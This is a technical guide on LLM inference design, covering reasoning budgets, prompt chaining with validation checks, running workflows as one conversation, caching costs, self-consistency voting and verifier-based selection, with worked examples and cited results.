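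The researchers measured this in two ways, the first more convincing than the second. First, they requested different reasoning budgets, so any drop in accuracy probably comes from the extra reasoning. Second, they sampled five replies to each question and compared the shorter with the longer. In that comparison, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions, but a model may write more when it is already failing to solve a question, so the length could result from the error rather than cause it. R1's accuracy did not show the same collapse when the researchers set the budget. They also did not find that longer reasoning hurt accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

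Step-by-step reasoning also seems to make models worse at recognising questions that have no definite answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models that answered directly recognised such questions 77.1% of the time. The rate dropped to 66.5% with the shortest instructed reasoning and to 62.1% with the longest. Accuracy on control questions that did have an answer stayed near or above 80% throughout. Since most of the drop appeared with even the shortest reasoning, a lower effort setting might not avoid it.

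On questions about what people know and believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks, and it attributes the harm from long reasoning to more complex tasks. All this evidence comes from tests designed to look for failures or from narrow kinds of question. It supports checking whether reasoning helps on a given task, but not turning reasoning off for ordinary mathematics or programming.

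### Queries that suit a direct answer

Recall is the clearest case where step-by-step reasoning helps little. If the model knows a fact, there are few intermediate results to write down, and if it doesn't, reasoning is unlikely to supply the fact. Sprague and colleagues found near-zero gains outside mathematics and logic, which fits this explanation. Across 14 models and 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, they counted 59 statistically significant gains. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where mathematics accounted for most of the benefit.

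Simple classification also suits a direct answer, as the stable yes/no and multiple-choice accuracy in *Thinking Inertia* suggests. OpenAI lists classification among the uses for "none", and some recent "decision models" score a fixed set of options in a single pass without writing any text. But multiple-choice questions can still benefit from reasoning. GPT-5.4's 12.7-point gain from reasoning came on such questions, many of them in demanding subjects. Labelling the kettle customer's message as a return request needs no reasoning, but deciding whether the deadline has passed requires a calculation.

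Less evidence supports answering directly for extraction tasks. OpenAI recommends a reasoning setting of "none" for fast information retrieval, and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* suggests a low thinking level for structured data extraction, but neither provides measurements. The nearest test is HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from passages in the prompt. Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of 0.7 points from reasoning on HotpotQA, and Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a similar benchmark. Extracting a stated date or name should need reasoning even less.

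Reasoning first delays the answer by the time the model takes to write the reasoning, which is too long for some applications. For this reason, OpenAI suggests setting reasoning effort to "none" for voice applications, though for GPT-5.5 it advises trying "low" first. It also suggests having the model write a short opening before it reasons, which gives the user something to read but does not make the answer arrive sooner.

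Direct answering works poorly for multi-step arithmetic, logic puzzles and long chains of relations, where step-by-step reasoning has the largest measured gains. The 15-point loss in *Thinking Inertia* suggests that direct answering can also hurt performance on open-ended questions. For agents, turning reasoning off may not save money. On tasks it solved at every reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Sun and colleagues report that running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much, mainly because the model had to reread the growing conversation on each extra call.

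### When a wrong answer costs more than the tokens

Answering directly saves a fraction of a cent but may cause a mistake that costs far more. Whether reasoning is worth the extra tokens depends on how much accuracy it adds and how much a correct answer is worth. In the example using Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices, reasoning that raised accuracy by 15 points paid for itself once a correct answer was worth 2.5 cents. A gain of only 0.7 points would still justify the tokens if a correct answer were worth 54 cents.

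Sun and colleagues also count the time a user spends waiting, which they value at the average American wage, $33.54 an hour. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, the 380 extra tokens take 3.8 seconds to generate, so the wait costs 3.5 cents, about nine times the price of the tokens.

| Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Break-even value of a correct answer, tokens only | With waiting time |
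|---|---|---|
| 15 points | $0.025 | $0.26 |
| 0.7 points | $0.54 | $5.60 |

A shop whose mistakes cost a few dollars should therefore let the model reason about refund deadlines, but has little reason to do so for sorting messages into folders. At the $333 per error that Zellinger and Thomson calculated for medical diagnosis, reasoning would cover both costs if it prevented one error in about 8,500 queries. The objection is persuasive whenever reasoning improves accuracy at all. It fails where reasoning makes no difference to accuracy, because the extra tokens are then wasted however expensive errors are. Where reasoning lowers accuracy, expensive errors are a reason to answer directly.

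If something outside the model can detect a wrong answer, the developer doesn't have to choose an effort level in advance. Sun and colleagues tested a procedure that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only after a failed check. On the terminal tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with a single run at a fixed high setting, and it cut the cost by 17.4%. The comparison favors the procedure, because it gets a second attempt when the first fails the check and the fixed setting gets only one. The saving is still useful for code that has tests to pass. A customer's question about a kettle usually has no such test, and an error may surface only when the customer complains.

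## Chains of calls, each working on the last one's output

Reason-then-answer is the shortest chain, with two calls working on one question. Prompt chaining can also split a job into different tasks, each handled by its own call. Anthropic describes this as trading a longer wait for higher accuracy, because each call has an easier task.

### Four steps for one contract

Suppose an importer needs Italian summaries of English supplier contracts, which run to about 6,000 tokens each. A developer could divide the work among four calls:

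1. Extract the parties, dates, amounts and notice period into a JSON record, which is text in a format that code can read.
2. Validate the record against the contract and correct any mistakes.
3. Summarise the contract from the corrected record.
4. Translate the summary into Italian.

Ordinary code checks what it can in each result before passing it to the next call. After the extraction, it can confirm that no field is empty and that every amount appears somewhere in the contract. After the translation, it can compare the amounts in the two versions. If a check fails, the code repeats the call, preferably with the error message in the prompt. After a set number of failures, it stops and sends the contract to a person.

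### How errors compound

Suppose each call is right 95% of the time and errors in different steps are independent. The summary is right only if all four steps are, which happens about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With ten steps, the figure would be about 60%.

Now add a check after each step that catches 80% of errors, never rejects a right output and allows one retry. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, trigger the check and succeed on the retry:

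step = 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

chain = 0.988⁴ = 0.953

The checks cut the failure rate from 19% to about 5%, and they add only one retry for every 25 calls.

A false alarm triggers an extra call and replaces a correct output with a new one that may be wrong. If the code also checks the retry and stops after a second rejection, false alarms can halt the chain when nothing is wrong.

| Check after each step | Right | Wrong but delivered | Stopped for a person |
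|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Catches 80% of errors, no false alarms | 95.3% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 10% of right outputs | 88.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Catches 80% of errors, but retries repeat the mistake | 81.5% | 3.5% | 15.1% |

The false alarms in the third row barely change the number of wrong summaries, but they send 7% of contracts to a person. About 70% of the outputs that cause those stops are correct.

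Real steps are rarely independent. A badly scanned contract may cause errors in all four steps, and when errors fall on the same contracts, the chain is right more often than the formula predicts. If the same 5% of contracts caused every error, the chain would be right 95% of the time without any checks. Some errors also do no harm, such as a wrong postcode that the summary leaves out.

Retries of the same step can be less independent than different steps. A model that misreads an ambiguous clause may well misread it again, as in the last row of the table. The check still has some value in that case because it reveals most of the failures.

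The formula can also overestimate a chain's reliability. If a developer tests the summarising call on complete records but the extraction call leaves things out, the summarising call will be less reliable in the chain than in the test. Measuring the whole chain is safer than multiplying figures for its parts.

### One long prompt or several short ones

A model can easily skip part of a long list of instructions. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) describes a team that asked Copilot, an AI assistant, to write a complete technical specification in one go. The results were plausible but generic, and some sections of the template were missing without warning. The team then split the work into separate phases for structure, content and validation, so code can count the sections before the content phase begins.

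*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) compared a single prompt with a chain of calls on 635 synthetic rules for a contact centre. A rule might raise a waiting customer's priority every ten seconds and end the conversation after three minutes. The model had to turn each rule into a DAG, a graph of actions without loops, written in JSON. In the single-prompt version, the model received the platform's whole vocabulary and wrote the JSON directly. In the chain, one call selected the relevant vocabulary, another wrote a compact description of the graph, and ordinary code expanded it into JSON.

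The chain raised GPT-5.3-chat's score, as graded by a judging model, from 56.4 to 80.6 and used about half as many prompt tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, which had less room to improve, rose from 84.1 to 88.8, while GPT-4.1 fell from 66.8 to 64.6. Most of GPT-5.3-chat's gain did not need a second model call, since a single call that wrote the compact description, followed by the same code, scored 77.2.

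Smaller models may benefit more from short prompts. *EffGen* (2026) compared single prompts with chains of three or four steps on Qwen2.5 7B. The chains raised the average success rate from 62.5% to 86%, with the largest gain on tasks that spanned several domains. Chains also give the model more tokens to work with, so splitting the task into steps may not explain the whole gain.

*Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) provides weaker evidence. Lazarev's system turns a month of research abstracts into a digest. The first call groups the papers into five themes and returns their identifiers as JSON, later calls write a paragraph on each theme, and a final call assembles the section. A carefully refined single prompt failed in three of six runs, sometimes because it returned only the themes. Lazarev reports a 100% success rate for the chain but ran it only once, and a system that fails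 half the time would have a 50% chance of passing that test.

Splitting a prompt into several calls does not always help. In preliminary experiments on sentiment analysis, *Are You Sure You're Positive?* (2025) found that a separate call for each element did no better than one prompt with numbered instructions. Splitting can also use many more tokens. On a creative writing task in *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a plan-and-execute method used ten times the highest token count among methods that left the division of the task implicit.

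Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now says that Claude handles most multistep reasoning internally, but still recommends chains for developers who need to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular sequence. According to Anthropic, the most common chain drafts a text, reviews it and then refines it.

### Context lost between steps

In the contract chain, the summarising call receives only the record. If the record lists "90 days" and "31 December" but omits that the buyer must give notice 90 days before that date, the summary cannot explain how to cancel.

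Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this kind of loss on two sets of mathematics problems with 21 open-weight models. In one version of each chain, every step after the first received only the previous step's output. In the other, those steps also received the original problem. Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the MATH-500 problems when later steps didn't receive the original problem and 55.5% when they did. A single chain-of-thought call solved 79.5%.

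The loss can occur even when no step makes a mistake. The chain's first call had to list the numerical quantities and the question. For the candle query in the previous section, it could correctly list 17, 24 and 39 but omit that 24 is the number of candles in each box. In a three-step version, adding an instruction to the first call to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same instruction reduced the loss on MATH-500 for all nine models tested.

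Showing a later step the original problem also helps, if that step comes after the information is lost. In one chain, giving the problem to the step after the loss raised Gemma's accuracy by 23.5 points, while giving it to the step before lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. For the importer, this means sending the contract to the summarising call as well. Across all the tests, showing every step the original problem increased token use by a median of 17%.

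The repaired chains still usually scored lower than a single call. With the main four-step design, they averaged 12 points lower and won only 17 of 104 comparisons. Models can often solve such problems in one call, which leaves little for a chain to improve, and the loss may be smaller on other tasks. It was smaller in all four comparisons on a task about the last letters of words, but these covered only two models.

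A chain also takes longer than a single call. If the four calls in the contract example write 1,900 tokens in total, the user waits 19 seconds at 100 tokens a second. A single call that wrote the 500-token Italian summary directly would take five seconds.

### Running the chain as one conversation

A developer can keep the steps but run them as successive turns of one conversation, so that no information is lost between them. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, argue that one conversation can reproduce any workflow whose calls all use the same model.

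Their proposition compares a system that makes a separate call for each step with one that keeps a single conversation and replaces the system message (the model's standing instructions) at each step. At every step, both systems give the same model the same instructions and history, so any given output is equally likely in either. That output joins the history for the next step, so by induction the two systems are equally likely to produce any given complete transcript.

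The proposition has three conditions:

- Tools return the same result whenever they receive the same input.
- The choice of the next step depends only on the visible history and tool results.
- The model generates text deterministically, or both systems use the same random numbers.

Ordinary deployments break all three. A stock database changes from hour to hour, code may choose a branch by looking up a customer's account, and model outputs vary even at temperature zero. These differences don't favor separate calls, because a single conversation can be run with the same code and tools. The proposition also holds for random outputs, because it concerns probabilities and each system can draw its own sample.

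The requirement for identical histories is a bigger obstacle. In the contract chain, the translating call receives only the summary. If all the steps ran in one conversation, the model would also read the contract, both versions of the record and the instructions for earlier steps. The extra text could help it choose the right legal term, or could lead it to add details deliberately left out of the summary.

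The system that Xu and colleagues tested also differs from the one in their proposition. It added each step's instructions to the end of the conversation, as if the user had written them, instead of replacing the system message. This keeps the cached conversation usable, which it wouldn't be if the system message changed.

### Whether one conversation costs less

Xu and colleagues' argument about cost depends on caching. Let L be the number of input tokens at a step, ΔL the number that are new since the previous step, and g the number of output tokens. The costs are proportional to:

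separate calls: sum of (L + g) over all steps

one conversation: sum of (ΔL + g) over all steps

ΔL can never exceed L, so under these formulas the conversation never costs more than separate calls. The formulas assume that separate calls cannot share cached text and that rereading cached text is free. Neither assumption holds for Anthropic's or OpenAI's caching, and OpenAI warns that keeping a session open does not guarantee reuse.

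In the contract example, suppose that each step has 300 tokens of instructions, each version of the record has 500 tokens and the summary has 400. With an input token priced at 1 unit and caching at Claude Sonnet 5.5's rates, the input costs are:

| Arrangement | Input cost in units |
|---|---|
| Separate calls, no caching | 14,600 |
| Separate calls, with the contract cached for the two steps that need it | 10,400 |
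| Separate calls, with the contract cached and sent to all four steps | 11,000 |
| One conversation with automatic caching | 11,800 |

One conversation is cheaper than separate calls without caching, but slightly more expensive than separate calls that put the contract first and share it.

### Results on coding, mathematics and questions

Xu and colleagues tested workflows designed by two programs, AFlow and their own OneFlow. These workflows can include votes and branches as well as chains. The table gives scores with GPT-4o mini and the cost of running each full test set.

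| Test | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1, $0.20 | 91.1, $0.20 | 91.6, $0.03 | 92.1, $0.02 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8, $0.39 | 78.8, $0.28 | 81.1, $0.07 | 81.4, $0.06 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6, $1.13 | 92.9, $0.70 | 93.0, $0.62 | 93.3, $0.39 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6, $2.34 | 53.8, $2.04 | 53.4, $0.82 | 54.1, $0.68 |
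| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1, $1.44 | 68.4, $0.53 | 73.5, $0.28 | 73.5, $0.28 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1, $0.77 | 81.1, $0.35 | 81.1, $0.32 | 81.7, $0.28 |

OneFlow's workflows did at least as well in one conversation as with separate calls on every test. AFlow's workflows scored about two points lower in one conversation on MATH and DROP and nearly four points lower on HotpotQA, where scores varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs. That put its HotpotQA workflow below a direct answer, which scored 71.1. One conversation can therefore match separate calls, but a developer has to test the particular workflow. On TravelPlanner, a set of 180 trip-planning tasks requiring tools, both programs' workflows had the same success rate in one conversation as with separate calls, and one conversation cost less.

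The costs for one conversation are estimates that count each token once and leave out the charge for rereading earlier tokens, so a real bill would be higher. The HotpotQA figure of $0.53 also looks too low, since the paper's token counts imply about $0.98.

Most of OneFlow's savings come from the design of its workflows. It starts with a single call and makes 20 rounds of changes. In each round, one model proposes an improvement after reading examples of failures, and another tries to make it cheaper. OneFlow tests the result on a fifth of the questions and scores it by accuracy minus weighted cost. The search favours a few calls with long prompts. Across the six tests, with each call run separately, AFlow's workflows cost $6.28 and OneFlow's cost $2.14. Running OneFlow's workflows as single conversations reduced its total only to $1.71.

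With Claude 3.5 Haiku, OneFlow's workflows cost more than AFlow's on HumanEval and MATH. None of these figures includes the cost of the search.

Xu and colleagues also measured real running times, using the open-weight Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval. Running AFlow's workflow in one conversation raised its score from 86.8% to 90.5%, or about five more problems out of 131, and took almost the same time. Running OneFlow's workflow that way barely changed its score but raised its average time from 4.3 seconds to 4.8.

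### When separate calls still make sense

Separate calls let a developer withhold information from a step. Voting depends on this, because a second attempt is not independent if its input includes the first. Withholding information can also be a precaution. If a supplier hides an instruction to the model in a contract, every later step of a single conversation will have it as input, but a separate call that translates only the summary will not.

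In a long job, the conversation eventually becomes too long or too expensive, and Xu and colleagues suggest summarising earlier turns. But a summary can drop context, as a handover can, and OpenAI warns that summarising can reset the cache.

Steps that need different tools don't always need separate calls. Changing the tool definitions invalidates Anthropic's cache for the whole conversation, but OpenAI lets developers keep one list of tools and restrict which ones the model may use at each step.

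A single-model conversation cannot reproduce a chain that uses different models for different steps. Xu and colleagues piloted such a chain, using AFlow to combine GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed workflow scored 85.5 on DROP, below the 87.5 that OneFlow reached with Haiku alone, but narrowly beat the best single-model workflows on MATH and HotpotQA. The pilot tested only one automatic search with two small models, so it is weak evidence about using a cheap model for easy steps and a strong one for hard steps. Xu and colleagues expect well-designed combinations of that kind to be useful.

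Different models cannot share cached text, but at current prices switching models need not be expensive. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens of new input, the same as Sonnet 5.5 costs for cached input, and Haiku's output costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet's. In the contract chain, translating with Haiku instead of Sonnet would save about 0.6 cents. If that lowered the translation's reliability from 95% to 90%, the unchecked chain's reliability would fall from 81% to 77%, and the saving would be worthwhile only if a correct summary was worth less than about 14 cents.

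## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

The calls in a vote work independently on the same query, unlike those in a chain. As in the refund example, a vote can correct an occasional mistake but not one that the model makes nearly every time.

### From samples to a winner

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

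1. Send the same chain-of-thought prompt n times, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary.
2. Extract the final answer from each output and put it in a standard form.
3. Return the most frequent answer.

If a₁ to aₙ are the extracted answers, the winner is the value a that maximises the number of samples with aᵢ = a.

For the candle query (17 boxes of 24 candles, 39 of them broken), five samples might end in "369", "369 candles", "The answer is 369", "359" and "408". Converting these to a standard form gives 369 three votes. Without that conversion, the code would count five different strings with one vote each. The vote compares only the final answers, so every sample that reaches 369 adds a vote for it, whatever its reasoning, even if it made two errors that happened to cancel out.

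Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and compared the vote with one answer generated by always taking the most likely next token. Voting raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM 540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much smaller model, gained three to seven points on the arithmetic tests. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the whole output. With PaLM on GSM8K, the best weighted version scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count.

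Voting has fewer errors to correct in newer models. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of the MATH-500 problems it was given with one sample and 99.6% with 15. On HotpotQA, 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. Loo also found that accuracy slipped at high sample counts and attributes this to the extra samples. However, Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and that model may have caused some of the drops in accuracy.

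### Five votes on a yes-or-no question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each sample is right with probability p, and the samples are independent. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three or exactly four of the five samples can be right. With p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. With p = 0.4, the vote is right only 32% of the time.

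A test set usually includes some questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time and others that it answers correctly less than half the time. If half the questions have a 90% chance of a correct answer and half have a 30% chance, a single sample is right 60% of the time on average. A vote of five raises accuracy on the easy questions to 99% but lowers it on the hard ones to 16%, for an average of 58%. Putting the 60% average into the formula would give 68% instead.

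The samples for any one question are still independent in this example. Errors are correlated across the test set because they fall on the same questions, so a question with one wrong sample is likely to have more.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average, half easy | Average, 60% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 59.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 57.7% | 66.0% |
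| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 54.9% | 63.9% |

In the last column, accuracy rises and then falls. The easy questions soon have almost nothing left to gain, while the hard ones keep getting worse. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 voted on high-school physics questions. They derive a formula for the best number of votes, K, when a share α of yes-or-no questions has success chance p₁ and the rest has p₂:

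K = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

The formula gives 2.6 for the mixture in the last column, which agrees with the peak at three votes. The condition printed with the formula would rule this mixture out, but its inequality sign appears to be reversed. Real tasks have more than two levels of difficulty, but a developer with a labelled test set can sample several answers to each question and count the questions the model gets wrong more often than right.

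### When wrong answers scatter

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If five samples of the candle query give 369, 369, 359, 408 and 379, then 369 wins with two votes. If the three wrong samples all give 359, then 359 wins by three votes to two, even though the model was right just as often.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, calculate how much a vote's accuracy can depend on whether the wrong answers agree. In their example, eight of 20 stored answers are correct, and the code draws nine of the 20 for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Developers therefore can't tell how well a vote would do from a log that records only whether each sample was correct. Those who may want to vote later should store the answers themselves.

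For open questions, voting works when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. A 30% chance of success is enough if no wrong answer reaches 30%. In multiple-choice questions, errors are spread across fewer answers, since a question with four options has only three wrong ones.

### How reasoning affects repeated errors

Reasoning models make fewer errors, but their wrong answers may vary less from sample to sample. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning on or off from the same weights, which avoids the differences in size and training that would confound a comparison between separate models. The 8B and 32B versions each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times per problem in each mode.

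For each problem, Althoubi computes a collision index, which is the probability that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is:

C = sum over a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose four samples of the candle query give wrong answers, three of them 359 and one 408. The index is then (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3), or 0.5.

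In all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on, and the median increase was 0.133. The table gives the results for the 32B model.

| Benchmark | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.594 | 0.163 |
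| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.771 | 0.590 |

The model gets different problems wrong in the two modes, and the harder ones it still gets wrong with reasoning on might lead to repeated errors anyway. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two errors in each mode, and reasoning still gave the higher index in all nine comparisons. A tenth, AMC with the 32B model, had only seven such problems, so its large gap in the table deserves little weight.

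More repeated errors should make voting less useful, and at first sight they do. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 0.011 for the four reasoning models in the study and by 0.035 for the four without reasoning. But the reasoning models already scored about 95% or 96% with one sample, so they had only about a third as many errors left to correct. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement,

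(accuracy with 8 − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1),

gives 0.250 for the reasoning models and 0.249 for the others. Voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed a larger share for the reasoning models (0.163 against 0.091).

Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes errors repeat but also reduces the number of problems where repetition matters. If most of the eight samples are right, the vote is almost certain to be right. The errors affect the outcome only when fewer than half the samples are right, and even then voting cannot help if none are. On average, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on.

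Developers still pay for the raw gains, even though these are misleading as evidence about reasoning. With reasoning, seven extra samples per query produce a gain of 0.011, so each additional correct answer takes about 640 extra samples. Without reasoning, it takes 200, and those samples are shorter.

### Hurting most problems while raising the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared the chance that one sample is right with the chance that a vote of 64 is right for each of the 198 problems in GPQA Diamond. Two small models without built-in reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered each problem at least 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

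Voting can lower accuracy on most problems and still raise the average if the gains on the rest are large enough. Suppose that on six out of ten problems, a sample is right 20% of the time and one wrong answer is more common. On the other four, a sample is right 60% of the time. With enough votes, accuracy falls to almost zero on the six and rises to almost 100% on the four, so the average rises from 36% to about 40%.

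GPQA's four options make this imbalance likely. Voting hurts when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The right answer's chance is then below 50%, so the loss must be under 50 points. But the right answer can win with little more than a quarter of the samples if the rest split evenly among the wrong answers, so a gain can approach 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

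For a service that answers many different questions, average accuracy matters more than the number of questions on which voting lowers accuracy. That number becomes more important if the same difficult question keeps coming back. With single samples, one customer in five might get the right answer to it, while with a large vote almost nobody would.

These results come from small models on one very hard benchmark. Llama's 27.3% is barely above the 25% that guessing would give, so Qwen's results are better evidence. Even Qwen's average gain is fragile, since a vote over 64 samples and a single sample both scored 31.8% on the 151 problems that Bahuguna had set aside for confirming the hypotheses.

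### What agreement says about correctness

On hard questions, near-unanimous agreement among samples is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 265,000 samples from runs by 53 people. On GPQA Diamond, agreement reached about 80% or more in 77% of the cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those. According to Althoubi, these figures are for GPT-4.1, and Ding's runs came from a graduate class that did not log exact model versions, so the percentages are rough.

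Part of that agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the majority's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Shuffling the options separately for each sample should help, because a preference for option B would then produce votes for different answers.

Larger models repeat errors too. Bahuguna describes a 2026 test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions that were each worded several ways. The models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors had at least 80% agreement across the wordings.

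Asking different models makes the votes less alike, though often not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of these questions. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so developers may gain the least from combining the most accurate models.

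### Stopping early or skipping the vote

In a vote of five, the winner is certain once three samples agree, so code that draws samples one at a time can stop there without changing the result. On a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, this takes 3.3 samples on average instead of five, and at 60% it takes 4.1. But the user waits longer than if all five calls were sent at once. A compromise is to send three calls at once and the other two only if the first three disagree, which takes about 3.5 samples on average at 90%.

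Other methods stop before the winner is certain. Adaptive-Consistency, from 2023, stops when the current leader looks statistically stable. Another rule, one of many listed in *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), stops when all the answers in a recent window agree. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) looks for agreement between a written solution and a program, which should be less likely to share a mistake than two written solutions. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) instead saves tokens by ending some reasoning traces early.

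Bahuguna tested a gate that draws eight samples and accepts the most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise, it takes a vote over 64 samples. *Concise-9B* (2026) starts from a procedure that uses less compute, drawing two samples and adding a third only if they disagree. The improved version generates extra answers of about 48 tokens from the first sample's reasoning and usually stops there if they agree.

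A gate can also decide whether to vote. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models with a billion parameters or fewer. The model answers once, and the gate uses signals from that attempt, such as the model's confidence in each token, to decide whether to run a vote among five answers.

| Method | Compared with | Samples or tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
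| Adaptive-Consistency, as Loo summarises it | Full vote | As little as 13% | Less than 0.1% lower |
| Bahuguna's agreement gate | Vote of 64 | 63% (Qwen), 71% (Llama) | 0.06 and 0.14 points lower |
| *Concise-9B* | Two samples, then a third if needed | 67% | 1,979 problems right instead of 1,984 |
| Yang and colleagues' gate | Vote of five | 21–64% | About 98–99% of the vote's accuracy |

All four methods save a substantial amount, but none outperforms the procedure it replaces. The retention figure for Yang and colleagues' gate is uncertain, with lower bounds between 76% and 86%.

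Agreement shows what a larger vote would probably return, but not whether the answer is right. If seven of eight samples give 359, another 56 samples will almost certainly give 359 too, so the gate can skip them whether or not 359 is right. To raise accuracy, the gate would have to detect problems where the leading answer is wrong. In Bahuguna's data, answers with at least 75% agreement were right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

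Bahuguna estimates that a perfect gate, which would choose the best number of votes for each problem, would add roughly 10 to 14 points over a single sample, but making that choice requires knowing the correct answers. On the tiny models that Yang and colleagues tested, a vote of five turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions. In 80% to 90% of these cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A narrow win is therefore a reason to doubt the answer, but it doesn't show which answer to return instead.

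The difficulty of the questions probably explains why the reported saving was large for Adaptive-Consistency and smaller in Bahuguna's test. Sampled answers agree early when a question is easy, and GPQA Diamond has few questions that are easy for models of that size.

Using the model's confidence does not clearly improve on counting answers. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes count-based stopping rules for treating every sample as equally informative, and uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop sampling. Althoubi weighted votes by confidence in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and found no significant improvement in any. The weighted vote returned the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) had more success with weights obtained by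 regenerating part of each sample's reasoning, which uses extra tokens. This was at least competitive with early stopping in most of its tests, but early stopping was clearly better in two tests where one sample was already almost as accurate as the vote.

### Selecting an answer with tests or a scorer

In best-of-n selection, the code generates n answers and something other than popularity picks one of them, such as a set of tests or a model trained to score solutions. If the check is perfect, a single right sample is enough:

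P(selection is right) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and five independent samples, the chance that at least one is correct is 83%, whereas a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right 16% of the time. Programming tasks suit sampling several answers and checking each one, because tests can reject a wrong program however many samples produced it. The tests have to be thorough, since otherwise the workflow can select a wrong program that happens to pass.

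A verifier's advantage over voting is greatest when the right answer is only slightly more common than the leading wrong one. Work cited in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this gap for voting, but only with the inverse of the gap when a verifier selects the answer. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the samples needed for voting and doubles those needed with a verifier.

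A developer can also combine the two methods, as in the filter-vote pattern that Chen and colleagues studied. A model first removes the answers it judges wrong, and the code then counts the rest, or all the original answers if none are left. A filter that tends to keep a common wrong answer over the correct one will make the vote worse. With GPT-3.5 on the physics questions, accuracy first fell and then rose as the number of calls increased.

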